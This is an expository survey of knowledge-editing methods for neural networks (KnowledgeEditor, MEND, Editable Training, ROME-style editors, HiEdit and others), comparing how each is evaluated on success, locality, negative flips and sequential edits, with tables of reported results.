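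De Cao and colleagues want an editor to preserve even the base model's wrong predictions, because an organisation may have analysed and tested the model extensively before putting it into production, and any unrequested change makes some of that work obsolete. They also want the probabilities to stay the same, so that nobody has to recalibrate a system that uses them. The argument is good for a carefully tested system but weaker for a model that is often wrong, since an edit that happens to repair a related mistake then scores lower on retain accuracy.

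They also write that Sinitsin and colleagues measured neither retain accuracy nor equivalence accuracy. They are right about retain accuracy, but they overlook a rough test of equivalence, in which edits to difficult photographs usually carried over to similar ones.

No single editor is best on all four measures, and De Cao and colleagues say there is no way to determine precisely how important each measure is. They therefore drew 1,000 random sets of weights and counted how often each editor had the better weighted score. This avoids relying on one set of weights, but it still assumes that all weightings are equally reasonable.

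### Negative flips

A company that replaces a whole classifier with a newer one has a similar problem. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, give the example of software that sorts a photo collection. The new version may make fewer mistakes overall and still mislabel photographs that the old version labelled correctly. They call each of these cases a negative flip, and the negative flip rate is

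NFR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ(new) ≠ yᵢ and ŷᵢ(old) = yᵢ]

where yᵢ is the true label of input i and ŷᵢ is a model's prediction. For the edit that breaks 100 of 10,000 predictions and repairs 100, the three counts differ as follows:

| | Drawdown | Negative flip rate | Changed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer becomes wrong | adds | counts | counts |
| Wrong answer becomes right | subtracts | ignored | counts |
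| Wrong answer becomes another wrong one | ignored | ignored | counts |
| Result in the example | 0% | 1% | 2% |

Flips are common even when the network's design stays the same. Two ResNet-152 networks, trained on the same ImageNet photographs from different random starting weights, were both 78.3% accurate but differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences are negative flips, replacing one network with the other breaks 5.2% of predictions without improving accuracy. Replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, with a ResNet-152 greatly reduced the error rate but still broke about 3% of predictions.

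To reduce flips, Yan and colleagues use focal distillation. They add a term to the new network's training loss that penalises differences from the old network's outputs:

Σᵢ [α + β · 1(ŷᵢ(old) = yᵢ)] · D(new, old)

In the best version, D is half the squared distance between the two networks' class scores. With α = 1 and β = 5, an image that the old network classified correctly counts six times as much as one it got wrong. They tested this by training a ResNet-18 on ImageNet twice, with the second network as the "update":

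| Training of the new network | α | β | Test error | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Copying the old network only where it was right | 0 | 1 | 31.52% | 5.25% |
| Copying the old network everywhere | 1 | 0 | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Focal distillation | 1 | 5 | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Old and new both ensembles of 16 networks | – | – | 25.98% | 1.70% |

Focal distillation removed almost two thirds of the flips but slightly increased error. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks, did better, but running 16 networks for every photograph takes too much computation for most uses.

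The second and third rows are relevant to whether wrong predictions should be preserved. Yan and colleagues want to preserve only the right ones, yet copying the old network everywhere prevented more flips than copying it only where it was right. They explain that the new network has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the images. This is a practical reason to stay close to the base model's mistakes too, even for someone who wants them corrected.

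Focal distillation helped less when the new network had more classes to learn. When the old network was trained on 500 classes and the new one on 1,000, the flip rate on the original classes fell only from 8.05% to about 7.1%. Starting the new network from the old one's weights did not prevent flips either. This matters for editing because every edit starts from the existing model's weights.

The measure spread to language tasks. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate, because a model with few errors cannot have many negative flips. The result is the share of the new model's errors that the old model would have avoided. For the two ResNet-18 networks, that share is about 21% with ordinary training and 8% with focal distillation. Work on image classifiers continues, for example in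 *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025).

The two lines of research seem to have developed separately. Yan and colleagues do not cite Sinitsin and colleagues, and the MEND paper does not cite Yan and colleagues. This is unfortunate, because retain accuracy measures how much an edit changed, and a negative flip rate would add how much of that change was harmful.

### How the terms settled

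The early papers used the same words to mean different things. De Cao and colleagues called an editor reliable if it updates a fact without affecting others, which combines what Sinitsin and colleagues called reliability and locality. De Cao and colleagues also used "generality" to mean that the editor works on models not specially prepared for editing, and "consistency" to mean that a correction also holds for paraphrases.

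Mitchell and colleagues went back to reliability and locality in roughly their original senses and used "generality" for paraphrases. Later authors mostly kept this scheme. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, list reliability, generalisation and locality as standard measures, along with portability, which concerns facts that follow from the edited one. Another set of names is also in use, as in Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*

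| Paper | Edited input | Equivalent inputs | Unrelated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinitsin and colleagues | reliability | one test, no name | locality |
| De Cao and colleagues | success rate | consistency, equivalence accuracy | retain accuracy |
| Mitchell and colleagues | reliability | generality | locality |
| Yang, Sun and colleagues | reliability | generalisation | locality |
| Liu and colleagues | efficacy | generalisation | specificity |

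Researchers agreed on terms but not on how to measure them. Mitchell and colleagues define locality as a small KL divergence between the base and edited models on unrelated inputs, but they report drawdown in accuracy or in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The earlier work of Sinitsin and colleagues has the same mismatch.

The mismatch affected at least one result. When Mitchell and colleagues edited two large T5 question-answering models, every editor they tried, including plain fine-tuning, lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. They suggest that the models may not have been fully trained for the task, so editing could also have trained them a little further. In that case, improvements could have hidden the damage.

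The edit success score combines reliability and generality. If each request has one rephrasing, an editor that fixes only the original wording scores 50%.

### Control inputs that are too easy

A control set of random questions can miss damage close to the edit. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this and give an example in which they edited a small T5 model to answer that the president of Mexico is Andrés Manuel López Obrador. The edited model then gave his name for the vice president too. Random control questions are unlikely to be about Mexican politics, so they would rarely catch this mistake during the editor's training or evaluation.

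The model's answer about the vice president was already wrong before the edit, so changing it would not have affected drawdown or counted as a negative flip. Harder control questions alone would therefore not have been enough. Detecting the change requires comparing the edited model's answer with the base model's.

The neighbouring subjects in CounterFact are harder controls, but the test only checks whether the old answer remains more likely than the new one. Liu and colleagues object that a model's predictions can change a lot without the model preferring that particular wrong answer, and the test will not detect the change.

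The usual test on zsRE questions has a different weakness. It compares the edited model's answer with the correct one, word piece by word piece, and uses teacher forcing, which means it supplies the correct earlier pieces. Once a model has been given "Massachusetts", it can continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Liu and colleagues checked this on an unedited Llama3-8B-Instruct by having another model judge its answers without teacher forcing, and only about 33% agreed with the dataset. Under teacher forcing, 40.6% of the word pieces matched on those questions and 37.6% matched on the rest, so the score hardly depends on whether the model knows the answer.

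They then made 2,000 edits at once with MEMIT and compared these tests with a direct measure of change, the share of questions for which the edited model's most likely first word piece was the same as the base model's:

| Control questions | Usual score before | Usual score after | Same first word piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 89.3% | 87.7% | 76.8% |
| zsRE | 38.5% | 43.4% | 43.6% |

On zsRE, the edited model scored higher than the original on unrelated questions by the usual measure, even though the first token had changed in more than half of its answers.

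This measure is close to Sinitsin and colleagues' formula and to retain accuracy, applied to the start of an answer. Liu and colleagues also propose comparing the five or ten most likely tokens, which makes the test less abrupt. They show that these scores follow the strength of MEMIT's penalty for disturbing other facts, but this is weak evidence, since almost any measure of distance from the base model would do the same. More convincingly, the measure ranks ten editors almost identically on the two datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.97. For the usual scores in the table, the correlation was −0.09, so an editor's rank on one dataset did not predict its rank on the other.

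However, the new measure probably overstates the damage, because it counts an answer as changed even when the edited model only drops an introductory phrase. Exact matches with the correct zsRE answers rose from 0.2% to 5.2% after the edits, which suggests that the model had learned to answer more briefly. Some of the changed first pieces may reflect only this brevity.

### Facts that follow from the edit

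Some predictions should change even though the edit did not request it. If an edit makes a model identify Boris Johnson as the UK's prime minister, the model should no longer describe him as a private citizen. Mitchell and colleagues use this example to point out that paraphrases do not test whether a model can apply the new fact. Zhu and colleagues had left the related question of inferences that combine several facts to future work.

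Implied facts also complicate the definition of locality. De Cao and colleagues propose that a prediction should change only if a revised fact influences it, so the answer about Johnson could change. In practice, they approximate "all other predictions" with a set of inputs other than the edited one. If that set included the question about Johnson, correctly changing the answer would lower retain accuracy. This rarely happens with random questions, but the more closely the control questions are related to the edit, the more carefully someone has to decide which answers should stay the same.

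Reversed questions test one of the simplest kinds of implied fact. Guo and colleagues cite published results in which editors for ordinary language models improved accuracy on these questions by less than three percentage points. Their own editor raised accuracy from 20.3% to 83.6% on Dream-7B, a second diffusion model. But that editor trains on reversed statements, so the gain is not evidence about other kinds of inference.

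### Realistic questions and repeated edits

Even the success rate, which seems the simplest measure, depends heavily on the test. Yang, Sun and colleagues built QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three widely used question-answering collections. They edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly, so the edits correct real errors, unlike edits that use the random labels on CIFAR-10 or the false statements in CounterFact. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model and evaluated it in two ways.

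The usual evaluation repeats the exact prompt from the edit, applies teacher forcing, cuts the output to the length of the right answer and gives credit for partial matches. The realistic one adds an instruction to the question, lets the model write until it stops, and has another language model judge the answer. The table shows success averaged over six editors and three language models, except that MEND could not run on one of the models:

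| Questions | Usual evaluation | Realistic evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% |
| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% |
| QAEdit | 95.6% | 38.9% |

Success also fell by more than 40 points on the older collections, so most of the drop comes from the evaluation rather than the new questions.

Cutting off the output hid the most errors. On Llama-3-8B, with the other settings favourable, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when the model could write until it stopped by itself, and fine-tuning's fell from 100% to 20.2%. Many edited models gave the right answer, then kept repeating it or added something false. One said April Fools' Day is on April 1st, then added that it ends at noon on April 2nd.

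The realistic score therefore combines two faults, failing to learn the fact and failing to stop after stating it. Users would encounter both, so the lower figures better indicate how these editors would perform in use. But the second fault may be easier to fix, and adding an instruction to the question raised fine-tuning's score from 20.2% to 52.8%. Guo and colleagues use a more lenient scale on QAEdit that counts partly correct answers separately. On two diffusion models, their editor made 32.5% and 44.6% of previously wrong answers at least partly correct.

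Side effects were small after a single edit but severe after many. Yang, Sun and colleagues applied 1,000 QAEdit corrections to each model one after another. Realistic success averaged 9.3%. They say this average excludes fine-tuning, but their table shows that it includes fine-tuning, which reached 40.5%. Without it, the average is about 3%. In a smaller test with MEMIT, they made 100 edits in five batches and rechecked earlier edits after each batch. Later batches quickly undid the first, and new edits also became less likely to succeed.

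Larger batches did not solve the problem. MEMIT worked best with all the edits in one batch and fine-tuning with one edit at a time, but neither reached 30% on Llama-3-8B after 1,000 edits.

Locality after the 1,000 edits averaged 21.3%, but results varied widely between editors. GRACE, which stores corrections outside the weights, scored 100% on all three models, leaving unrelated answers unchanged, while the other editors averaged about 4%. But under realistic conditions GRACE gave the requested answer to only about 2% of the edited questions, because its stored corrections rarely matched the questions they were meant to fix.

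## Learned editors for language models, and limits on outputs instead of weights

KnowledgeEditor and MEND, both from 2021, address the problem of changing one prediction while keeping the rest, which Sinitsin and colleagues had posed mostly for image classifiers. Like Editable Training, both methods train on example edits in advance, but they train a second network, called a learned editor, to produce the weight change. The base model stays unchanged until someone requests a correction.

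### Objections to the earlier methods

De Cao and colleagues have three objections to Editable Training. First, it requires computationally demanding special training of the network itself, which was feasible for a translation model but is a problem for a large pre-trained language model. Second, it is sensitive to many settings, such as the weights of the editing terms in the objective and the choice of layers. Third, it only penalises the edited model for departing from the earlier predictions, whereas they want to constrain those departures. Improvements in other terms of the objective can outweigh a penalty. When the penalty's weight, c_loc, is 0.01, as in one of the CIFAR-10 experiments, an average KL divergence of 1 adds only 0.01 to the objective.

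Zhu and colleagues constrained the weights. De Cao and colleagues object that a tiny change in the weights can completely change the output for many inputs. In BERT-Base, for example, a unit may add up 768 inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If every input has size 1 and every weight may move by 0.002, the sum can move by up to 768 × 0.002 = 1.536. This worst case occurs when each weight moves in the direction that matches the sign of its input. Other units in the layer can shift in the same way, and later layers use all of their outputs.

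A norm bound can also be too strict. If a weight's input is zero on all unrelated examples, that weight could change a lot without affecting any of them, but the bound restricts it like every other weight.

Finally, they complain that somebody has to search for the right layers to fine-tune. KnowledgeEditor can modify nearly all of a Transformer's weight matrices and learns which ones to change.

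### How KnowledgeEditor computes a weight change

An edit request consists of an input x, the current prediction y and the wanted prediction a. The editor handles it in one pass:

1. A small recurrent network reads the text of all three and summarises them in a vector.
2. Ordinary backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss for the wanted prediction, as in fine-tuning.
3. For each weight matrix W, five small networks turn the summary into four vectors and a single number η.
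4. The four vectors form two matrices, A and B, and the weight change is

ΔW = σ(η) · (A ⊙ ∇_W L + B)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so A rescales each entry of the gradient and B adds an offset. The sigmoid function σ turns η into a number between 0 and 1, which lets the editor leave a matrix almost unchanged.

A and B are outer products, so each entry is the product of one number from a first vector and one from a second. A matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns has 589,824 entries, but the editor produces only 3,073 numbers for it. Even so, the editor for BERT-Base has 54 million weights, about half as many as the model it edits.

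Without the gradient as an input, the editor took about ten times as long to reach the same accuracy on a fact-checking task, and never reached it on a question-answering task. Yet the trained editor's changes were almost unaligned with the gradient, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.02, compared with 0.45 for fine-tuning. De Cao and colleagues note that the editor may have found directions that do less damage, but also that cosine similarity tends toward zero in so many dimensions anyway.

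### Training under a limit on outputs

The editor's own weights, φ, solve this problem over a large set of practice edits:

minimise Σ L(θ′; x̂, a), summed over x and any paraphrases x̂

subject to Σ KL( p(·|x′, θ) ‖ p(·|x′, θ′) ) ≤ m, summed over other inputs x′

Here θ′ is the base model's weights plus the change the editor proposes. The limit m applies to the model's outputs, regardless of how far the weights move. Paraphrases are optional and used only in training, so the editor receives only the original wording at editing time.

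No practical algorithm solves this problem exactly, so De Cao and colleagues add the constraint to the loss with a multiplier:

min over φ, max over α ≥ 0 of L + α · (C − m)

C is the KL divergence, estimated on a small random sample of other inputs. While C exceeds m, training raises α, which penalizes the violation more heavily, and it lowers α again when C is below m.

The limit, m, also tightens during training. For fact-checking, it starts at 0.1 and shrinks by a fifth whenever more than 90% of practice edits succeed, until it reaches 0.001. If the base model gives a claim a 90% chance of being true, a divergence of 0.1 allows that probability to fall to about 72%, and 0.001 allows only about 88.6%.

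In practice the constraint is a penalty whose weight adjusts automatically during training, so the method differs less from Editable Training than the word "constraint" suggests. The constraint holds at best on average over the practice edits, and it is not checked when the finished editor handles a new request. The advantage is that researchers don't have to guess the right weight for the penalty, though they still have to choose the final value of m.

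### Testing the two kinds of limit

To compare the limits directly, De Cao and colleagues trained a second version of their editor with an L2 bound on the weight change instead of the KL bound. They also ran fine-tuning with the weight limit of Zhu and colleagues. "Kept" is retain accuracy, the share of other predictions that an edit leaves as they were, and the paraphrases come from automatic translation:

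| Editor | Fact-checking: success | Kept | Paraphrases | Questions: success | Kept | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with weight limit, first layer | 100% | 99.44% | 40.30% | 81.44% | 92.86% | 72.63% |
| Fine-tuning with weight limit, all layers | 100% | 94.07% | 83.30% | 80.65% | 95.56% | 76.41% |
| Learned editor, L2 limit | 99.10% | 45.10% | 99.01% | 99.10% | 46.66% | 97.16% |
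| Learned editor, KL limit (KnowledgeEditor) | 98.80% | 98.14% | 82.69% | 94.65% | 98.73% | 86.50% |
| KnowledgeEditor trained with paraphrases | 98.50% | 98.55% | 95.25% | 94.12% | 98.56% | 91.20% |

With the L2 limit, the learned editor left only 45.10% of the fact-checking predictions unchanged, less than the 50% expected from random guessing between the two possible labels. The model's accuracy fell from 77.1% to about 50%, a relative drop of 35%. The most likely explanation is that an edit made the model give the requested label to almost any claim, which would also explain the 99% on paraphrases. The KL limit raised the share of unchanged predictions to 98.14%.

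The result is strong evidence that a learned editor needs a limit on outputs, but weaker evidence against weight limits in general. The L2 version was trained without unrelated inputs, so it could not learn which changes do damage. The two versions therefore differed in both the kind of limit and the information available to the editor.

Zhu and colleagues' method, which also limits only the weights, did far better than the L2 version. On fact-checking, it kept between 94.07% and 99.44% of predictions, and every edit succeeded. On question answering, the limit raised the share of kept answers from 67.55% to 95.56% when all layers could change.

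Constrained fine-tuning was less reliable there, with only about 80% of edits succeeding. A looser limit might have helped. De Cao and colleagues tried five values, none above 0.001, and chose among them by the sum of success and retain accuracy. In one BERT experiment, Zhu and colleagues had obtained their best average with a limit of 0.004. On fact-checking, constrained fine-tuning was weak on paraphrases, but only when the first layer alone could change. When all layers could change, it handled paraphrases about as well as KnowledgeEditor did without paraphrase training.

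KnowledgeEditor was not perfectly reliable, because it makes only one attempt. Applying it repeatedly until the prediction changed raised success on questions to 99.23%, although it was trained only to make single changes. This reintroduces the gradient editor's loop and stopping rule.

### MEND and the shape of a gradient

MEND also uses a trained network to produce weight changes, but the network's only input is the gradient. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, the gradient has 100 million entries. A network that takes all of them as input would be too large to be practical, since even a single linear layer that maps them to the two vectors of an outer product would need 2 trillion weights.

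Mitchell and colleagues avoid this because the gradient from one example contains far less information than its size suggests. Suppose a layer multiplies its input u by the matrix W to get the output z = Wu. The weight in row i and column j affects only the output zᵢ, and it does so in proportion to uⱼ. The chain rule then gives

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢ uⱼ

where δᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to zᵢ. The whole gradient is the outer product of δ and u. If u is (1, 2, 0) and δ is (3, −1), the gradient's rows are (3, 6, 0) and (−1, −2, 0). For a matrix with d rows and d columns, the two vectors hold 2d numbers and determine all d² entries. At d = 10,000 that is 20,000 numbers instead of 100 million.

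MEND's editor takes u and δ and returns two new vectors of the same lengths, ũ and δ̃. The edited weights are

W̃ = W − α δ̃ ũᵀ

with a learned step size α for each layer. In text, every word piece contributes its own pair of vectors. MEND transforms each pair separately and adds up the resulting changes.

Replacing u with ũ changes which other inputs an edit affects. For another input u′, the layer's output changes by −α δ̃ (ũ · u′), so an input whose dot product with ũ is zero is unaffected at that layer. In the two-input logistic model from earlier, an ordinary gradient step to correct the input (1, 2) moves the weights along (1, 2), which also changes the class of (2, 3). An editor could instead move them along (−3, 2), which has a dot product of 1 with (1, 2) and 0 with (2, 3). A step of 1.1 in that direction raises the first score from −1 to 0.1 and leaves the second at −1, but it also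 lowers the score of (1, −1) from 2 to −3.5. With only two weights, no editor can correct (1, 2) without changing the class of at least one of the other two inputs. A layer with thousands of input dimensions has many more directions to choose from.

Training resembles Editable Training without its first term:

L_MEND = 0.1 · L_e + L_loc

L_e is the cross-entropy of the wanted answer on a paraphrase, and L_loc is the KL divergence between the base and edited models on a random other input. The weights of these terms are fixed, so MEND again uses the kind of penalty that De Cao and colleagues had criticised. Its objective also includes a term for generalisation, which Editable Training lacked. Training does not change the base model's weights, so it needs no second-order gradients, and it took less than a day on a single graphics card even for a model with 11 billion weights.

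At first, the editor only rescales u and δ, so its first edits are much like ordinary gradient steps, and training gradually improves on them. On distilGPT-2, a small text generator, using a random start instead reduced edit success from 86% to 27%. Leaving out the rescaling, which brings the inputs to a common size, reduced it to 2%.

The results for the two learned editors differ on which weights to edit. When unrestricted, KnowledgeEditor mostly changed the attention weights, which determine which word pieces influence one another. MEND worked better on the feedforward layers, where its edits to GPT-J succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 54% in the attention layers. Both findings may be right, since the models and tasks differ, but the weights an editor changes are not necessarily the best ones to edit.

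### MEND compared with Editable Training

On small models, Editable Training was roughly as good as MEND or better. Success in this table covers the edited inputs and equivalent ones:

| Editor | BERT, fact-checking: success | Loss of accuracy | BART, questions: success | Loss of accuracy | distilGPT-2, text: success | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 76% | under 0.1 points | 96% | under 0.1 points | 29% | 0.938 |
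| Editable Training | 99% | 0.3 points | 99% | under 0.1 points | 93% | 0.094 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 95% | 0.4 points | 98% | under 0.1 points | 25% | 0.595 |
| MEND | over 99% | under 0.1 points | 98% | 0.2 points | 86% | 0.225 |

In the text-generation task, the model must continue a passage with ten particular word pieces, which is harder than giving a short answer. Editable Training had the clearest lead on this task, and KnowledgeEditor did worst. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that KnowledgeEditor's single pair of outer products per matrix is too simple for so much new information, whereas MEND's changes grow more complex with the length of the text.

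In a 2022 talk, Mitchell and colleagues reported that Editable Training ran out of memory on T5-XL, a model with about 3 billion weights. The method has to keep a second copy of the original model, compute gradients for every layer, and differentiate through the edit. The experiments used a single graphics card and no memory-saving techniques, so the failure shows that the method needs a lot of memory but doesn't rule out using it on a model this size.

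The other editors did run:

| Editor | GPT-Neo (2.7 billion): success | Rise in perplexity | GPT-J (6 billion): success | Rise in perplexity | T5-XL: success | T5-XXL (11 billion): success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 55% | 0.195 | 80% | 0.125 | 58% | 87% |
| Fine-tuning with KL penalty | 40% | 0.026 | 36% | 0.109 | 55% | 85% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 0% | 0.137 | 1% | 0.068 | 3% | 4% |
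| MEND | 81% | 0.057 | 88% | 0.031 | 88% | 89% |

The second row shows the effect of limiting outputs by adding the KL term to ordinary fine-tuning. On GPT-Neo, this greatly reduced the damage but made fewer edits succeed. On GPT-J, it more than halved the success rate for a small gain in locality. A limit on outputs therefore does not produce good edits by itself. The editor also has to find changes that satisfy the limit, which MEND learned to do from practice. MEND's advantage varies, and on the largest model it beat plain fine-tuning by only two points.

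The biggest difference between MEND and Editable Training appeared when Mitchell and colleagues made several edits to BART at once:

| Simultaneous edits | Editable Training: success | MEND: success | Editable Training: loss of accuracy | MEND: loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | under 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| 5 | 94% | 97% | 0.7 points | 0.5 points |
| 25 | 35% | 89% | 0.5 points | 1.1 points |
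| 75 | 16% | 78% | 0.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 125 | 11% | 67% | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |

The paper's text gives MEND's success at 25 edits as 96%, but its table gives 89%. Both figures are far above the 35% for Editable Training.

The comparison may understate what Editable Training can do. To save computation, the new implementation allows only one gradient step per edit, whereas Sinitsin and colleagues allowed up to ten on CIFAR-10, stopping once the constraint held. The single step has to satisfy all 25 requests together, and further steps could have corrected those it missed. But MEND performed much better with the same one-step limit.

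MEND's edits can also change a model's answers to related questions. When Mitchell and colleagues edited a T5 model with 770 million weights to answer that Opel makes the Astra, it also named Opel as the maker of the F-150 and the Golf. It had answered both of those questions correctly before the edit.

### Calculating the change to one layer

ROME and its successors need no trained editor, because they calculate the change to a layer with a formula. They treat a weight matrix W in a feedforward layer as a memory that turns a key k, the layer's input at the subject of a fact, into a value v = Wk. As Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, summarise it, the standard approach chooses the change Δ that minimises

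‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + β ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

K₁ and V₁ are the keys and new values of the edited facts, and K₀ and V₀ are the keys and values of facts to preserve. The second term also limits outputs, but only those of one layer instead of the whole model, so the problem can be solved exactly. For a single edit, the solution is again an outer product, and it avoids the directions that the preserved keys use most. MEND learns such directions from practice edits, whereas these methods calculate them from a large sample of text.

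Later versions mostly change how the limit works. AlphaEdit restricts changes to directions that the preserved keys hardly use. GEDIT, by Liu and colleagues, fully protects the most heavily used directions and otherwise relaxes the limit for difficult edits and tightens it for easy ones. *ManiEdit* (2026) describes MOSE as multiplying the weights by an orthogonal matrix instead of adding a change to them, which better preserves the size of the weight matrix. This still restricts the weights, but not by limiting how far each may move.

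### Learned editors since MEND

Researchers still use MEND's design but have changed what they train the editor on. Mitchell and colleagues trained the original editor on an unedited base model. After thousands of edits, the model's gradients may be quite different, and the original editor was not trained to preserve earlier corrections.

RLEdit, from 2025, trains on whole sequences of edits. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *HiEdit* that RLEdit treats editing as a reinforcement learning problem, in which each weight change is an action and a lower loss means a higher reward. The loss after each edit also covers the edits made shortly before it, so the editor learns not to undo them. HiEdit keeps this training method and adds a second network that chooses which layers to change for each fact. The network that computes the changes can have the same architecture as MEND.

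Wang and colleagues made 8,000 edits one after another, using zsRE questions:

| Editor | Llama-3-8B: edited questions | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions | Gemma-2-9B: edited questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.58 | 35.89 | 38.64 | 32.75 | 39.46 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.16 | 8.11 | 1.95 | 35.38 | 30.46 |
| AlphaEdit | 16.22 | 14.58 | 3.87 | 15.79 | 20.21 |
| MEND | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 20.78 | 12.34 |
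| RLEdit | 81.43 | 79.49 | 42.73 | 69.11 | 25.17 |
| HiEdit | 82.10 | 79.99 | 48.42 | 82.12 | 32.40 |

Training on sequences made an enormous difference. MEND destroyed Llama-3 completely, while RLEdit and HiEdit still gave about four fifths of the requested answers.

The scores on unrelated questions are harder to interpret because they again compare the model's answers with the dataset's, not with the model's own earlier answers. With HiEdit, the score rose from 38.64 before the edits to 48.42 after them, so many answers changed, even if they became more like the dataset's. On CounterFact, with a stricter measure, HiEdit gave the requested answer in only 31.66% of cases, and the score on unrelated prompts fell from 21.74 to 10.80.

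The choice of layers mattered mainly for these side effects. When Wang and colleagues picked layers at random, Llama-3's score on edited questions stayed above 80, but its score on unrelated questions fell to between 30 and 34.

HiEdit's loss limits changes to both outputs and weights, using a KL term for unrelated inputs and a penalty on the size of the weight change. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* also adds a small penalty of the second kind when it trains MEND. So limits on outputs did not completely replace limits on weights after the dispute of 2021.

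HiEdit's KL term compares the model after each edit with the model just before it, not with the original base model, so small changes can add up. If each of 8,000 edits lowered the probability of some answer by a hundredth of a percentage point, the total drop would be 80 points. The older limit used by Zhu and colleagues prevents this kind of drift in the weights.

*PropMEND* (2025) trains MEND on questions whose answers follow from a new fact, instead of on paraphrases of the fact. It also accepts the fact as ordinary text and edits lower layers, which worked better for answering such questions. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate the weights of extra neurons for large batches of edits.

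Some of this work leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaces the model's internal representation of a name, such as a person's, whenever that name appears in a prompt. It keeps the familiar KL term for unrelated facts and handled 10,000 edits at once. But its network learns one particular collection of edits, so it cannot take a new request without further training. The main attraction of KnowledgeEditor and MEND was that they could.

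Researchers have also trained networks to convert whole documents into weight changes. According to *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), the network in *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) reads a document once and produces a LoRA add-on for the language model. *Internalizer* (2026) does this for a model with 284 billion weights, about 25 times as many as the largest model MEND edited. On unseen documents, the add-on raised accuracy at predicting the next word piece by roughly 22 points, to 84.9%, without the document in the prompt. This test measures how well the model can reproduce a text, which is easier than correcting an answer the model already gives.

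Combining several such changes is still difficult. MEND adds them up, and its success fell from 98% to 67% as the number of edits rose to 125. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, found that the add-ons a network generates for different documents point in much more similar directions than those from ordinary fine-tuning, which probably makes them more likely to interfere with each other. The team got better results by first combining the network's internal representations of the documents, then generating a single add-on from that combination.

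### The return to image classifiers

Mitchell and colleagues had suggested that future work might use MEND to relabel a whole class of images from one example. Researchers first applied learned editors to images again in language models that accept pictures. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, adapts MEND's network to edit one chosen layer of such a model.

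In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested KnowledgeEditor and MEND, alongside their own editor, on vision Transformers that classify images. To find real mistakes, they compared the classifier with a stronger one on a large collection of Flickr photographs and kept the photographs on which the two disagreed most. This gave 2,354 photographs in 16 groups, such as volleyballs that the classifier mistook for basketballs. They added 860 generated images in the style of oil paintings and 1,092 with stage lighting. An edit generalises if correcting one image in a group also corrects the others.

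They also made the control set harder by selecting 2,071 images on which the classifier's prediction was already close to changing. Most ordinary ImageNet photographs are so easy to classify that an edit rarely changes their predicted labels.

Nearly every editor could correct the classifier's error on the chosen image, but none combined perfect generalisation with perfect locality. KnowledgeEditor and MEND had low locality on the natural photographs and generalised poorly on the generated images. ROME, designed for language models, did not transfer well to vision Transformers.

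The editor that Yang and colleagues propose learns where to make changes and leaves the changes themselves to gradient descent. Its network looks at the misclassified image and produces a mask, a list of zeros and ones that determines which weights may move. Training works as follows:

1. Paste a patch from another photograph onto an ordinary one, which usually changes the classifier's prediction.
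2. Let the network choose a mask for the altered image.
3. Take several gradient steps on the chosen weights, to bring the prediction back to what it was for the unaltered photograph.
4. Update the network so that these steps work better and the mask selects fewer weights.

The practice edits and inner gradient steps resemble Editable Training, but the classifier itself stays unchanged. Surprisingly, no term in the objective measures the effect on other images. Only the penalty on the number of weights in the mask protects them, and it limits weights rather than outputs.

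It still gave the best balance between generalisation and locality of all the methods tested. Users can adjust that balance by changing the mask's threshold. The strictest setting changes 0.83% of the classifier's weights, which improves locality but corrects fewer similar images.

The choice of weights matters as well as their number. Random masks of the same size did clearly worse once they covered less than 1.65% of the weights. The learned masks also overlapped much more for images from the same group than for images from different groups. So the network seems to have found weights connected to particular kinds of mistake, without any information about what those mistakes were.

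The comparison is not entirely fair to the older editors, KnowledgeEditor and MEND, whose poor performance may come partly from the choice of layers. Yang and colleagues had found that layers 8 to 10 of the 12 were the best to edit, and they used those layers for both their own method and plain fine-tuning. KnowledgeEditor and MEND edited the last three layers, as is usual for language models.

Rule rewriting, an older approach to classifiers from Santurkar and colleagues, requires more information from the user than the learned mask, which needs only the image and its correct label. Yang and colleagues point out that rule rewriting requires somebody to know which visual concept causes the mistake, where it appears in the image, and which familiar concept should replace it. Averaging the learned masks from two or three images with the same fault improved the results further.
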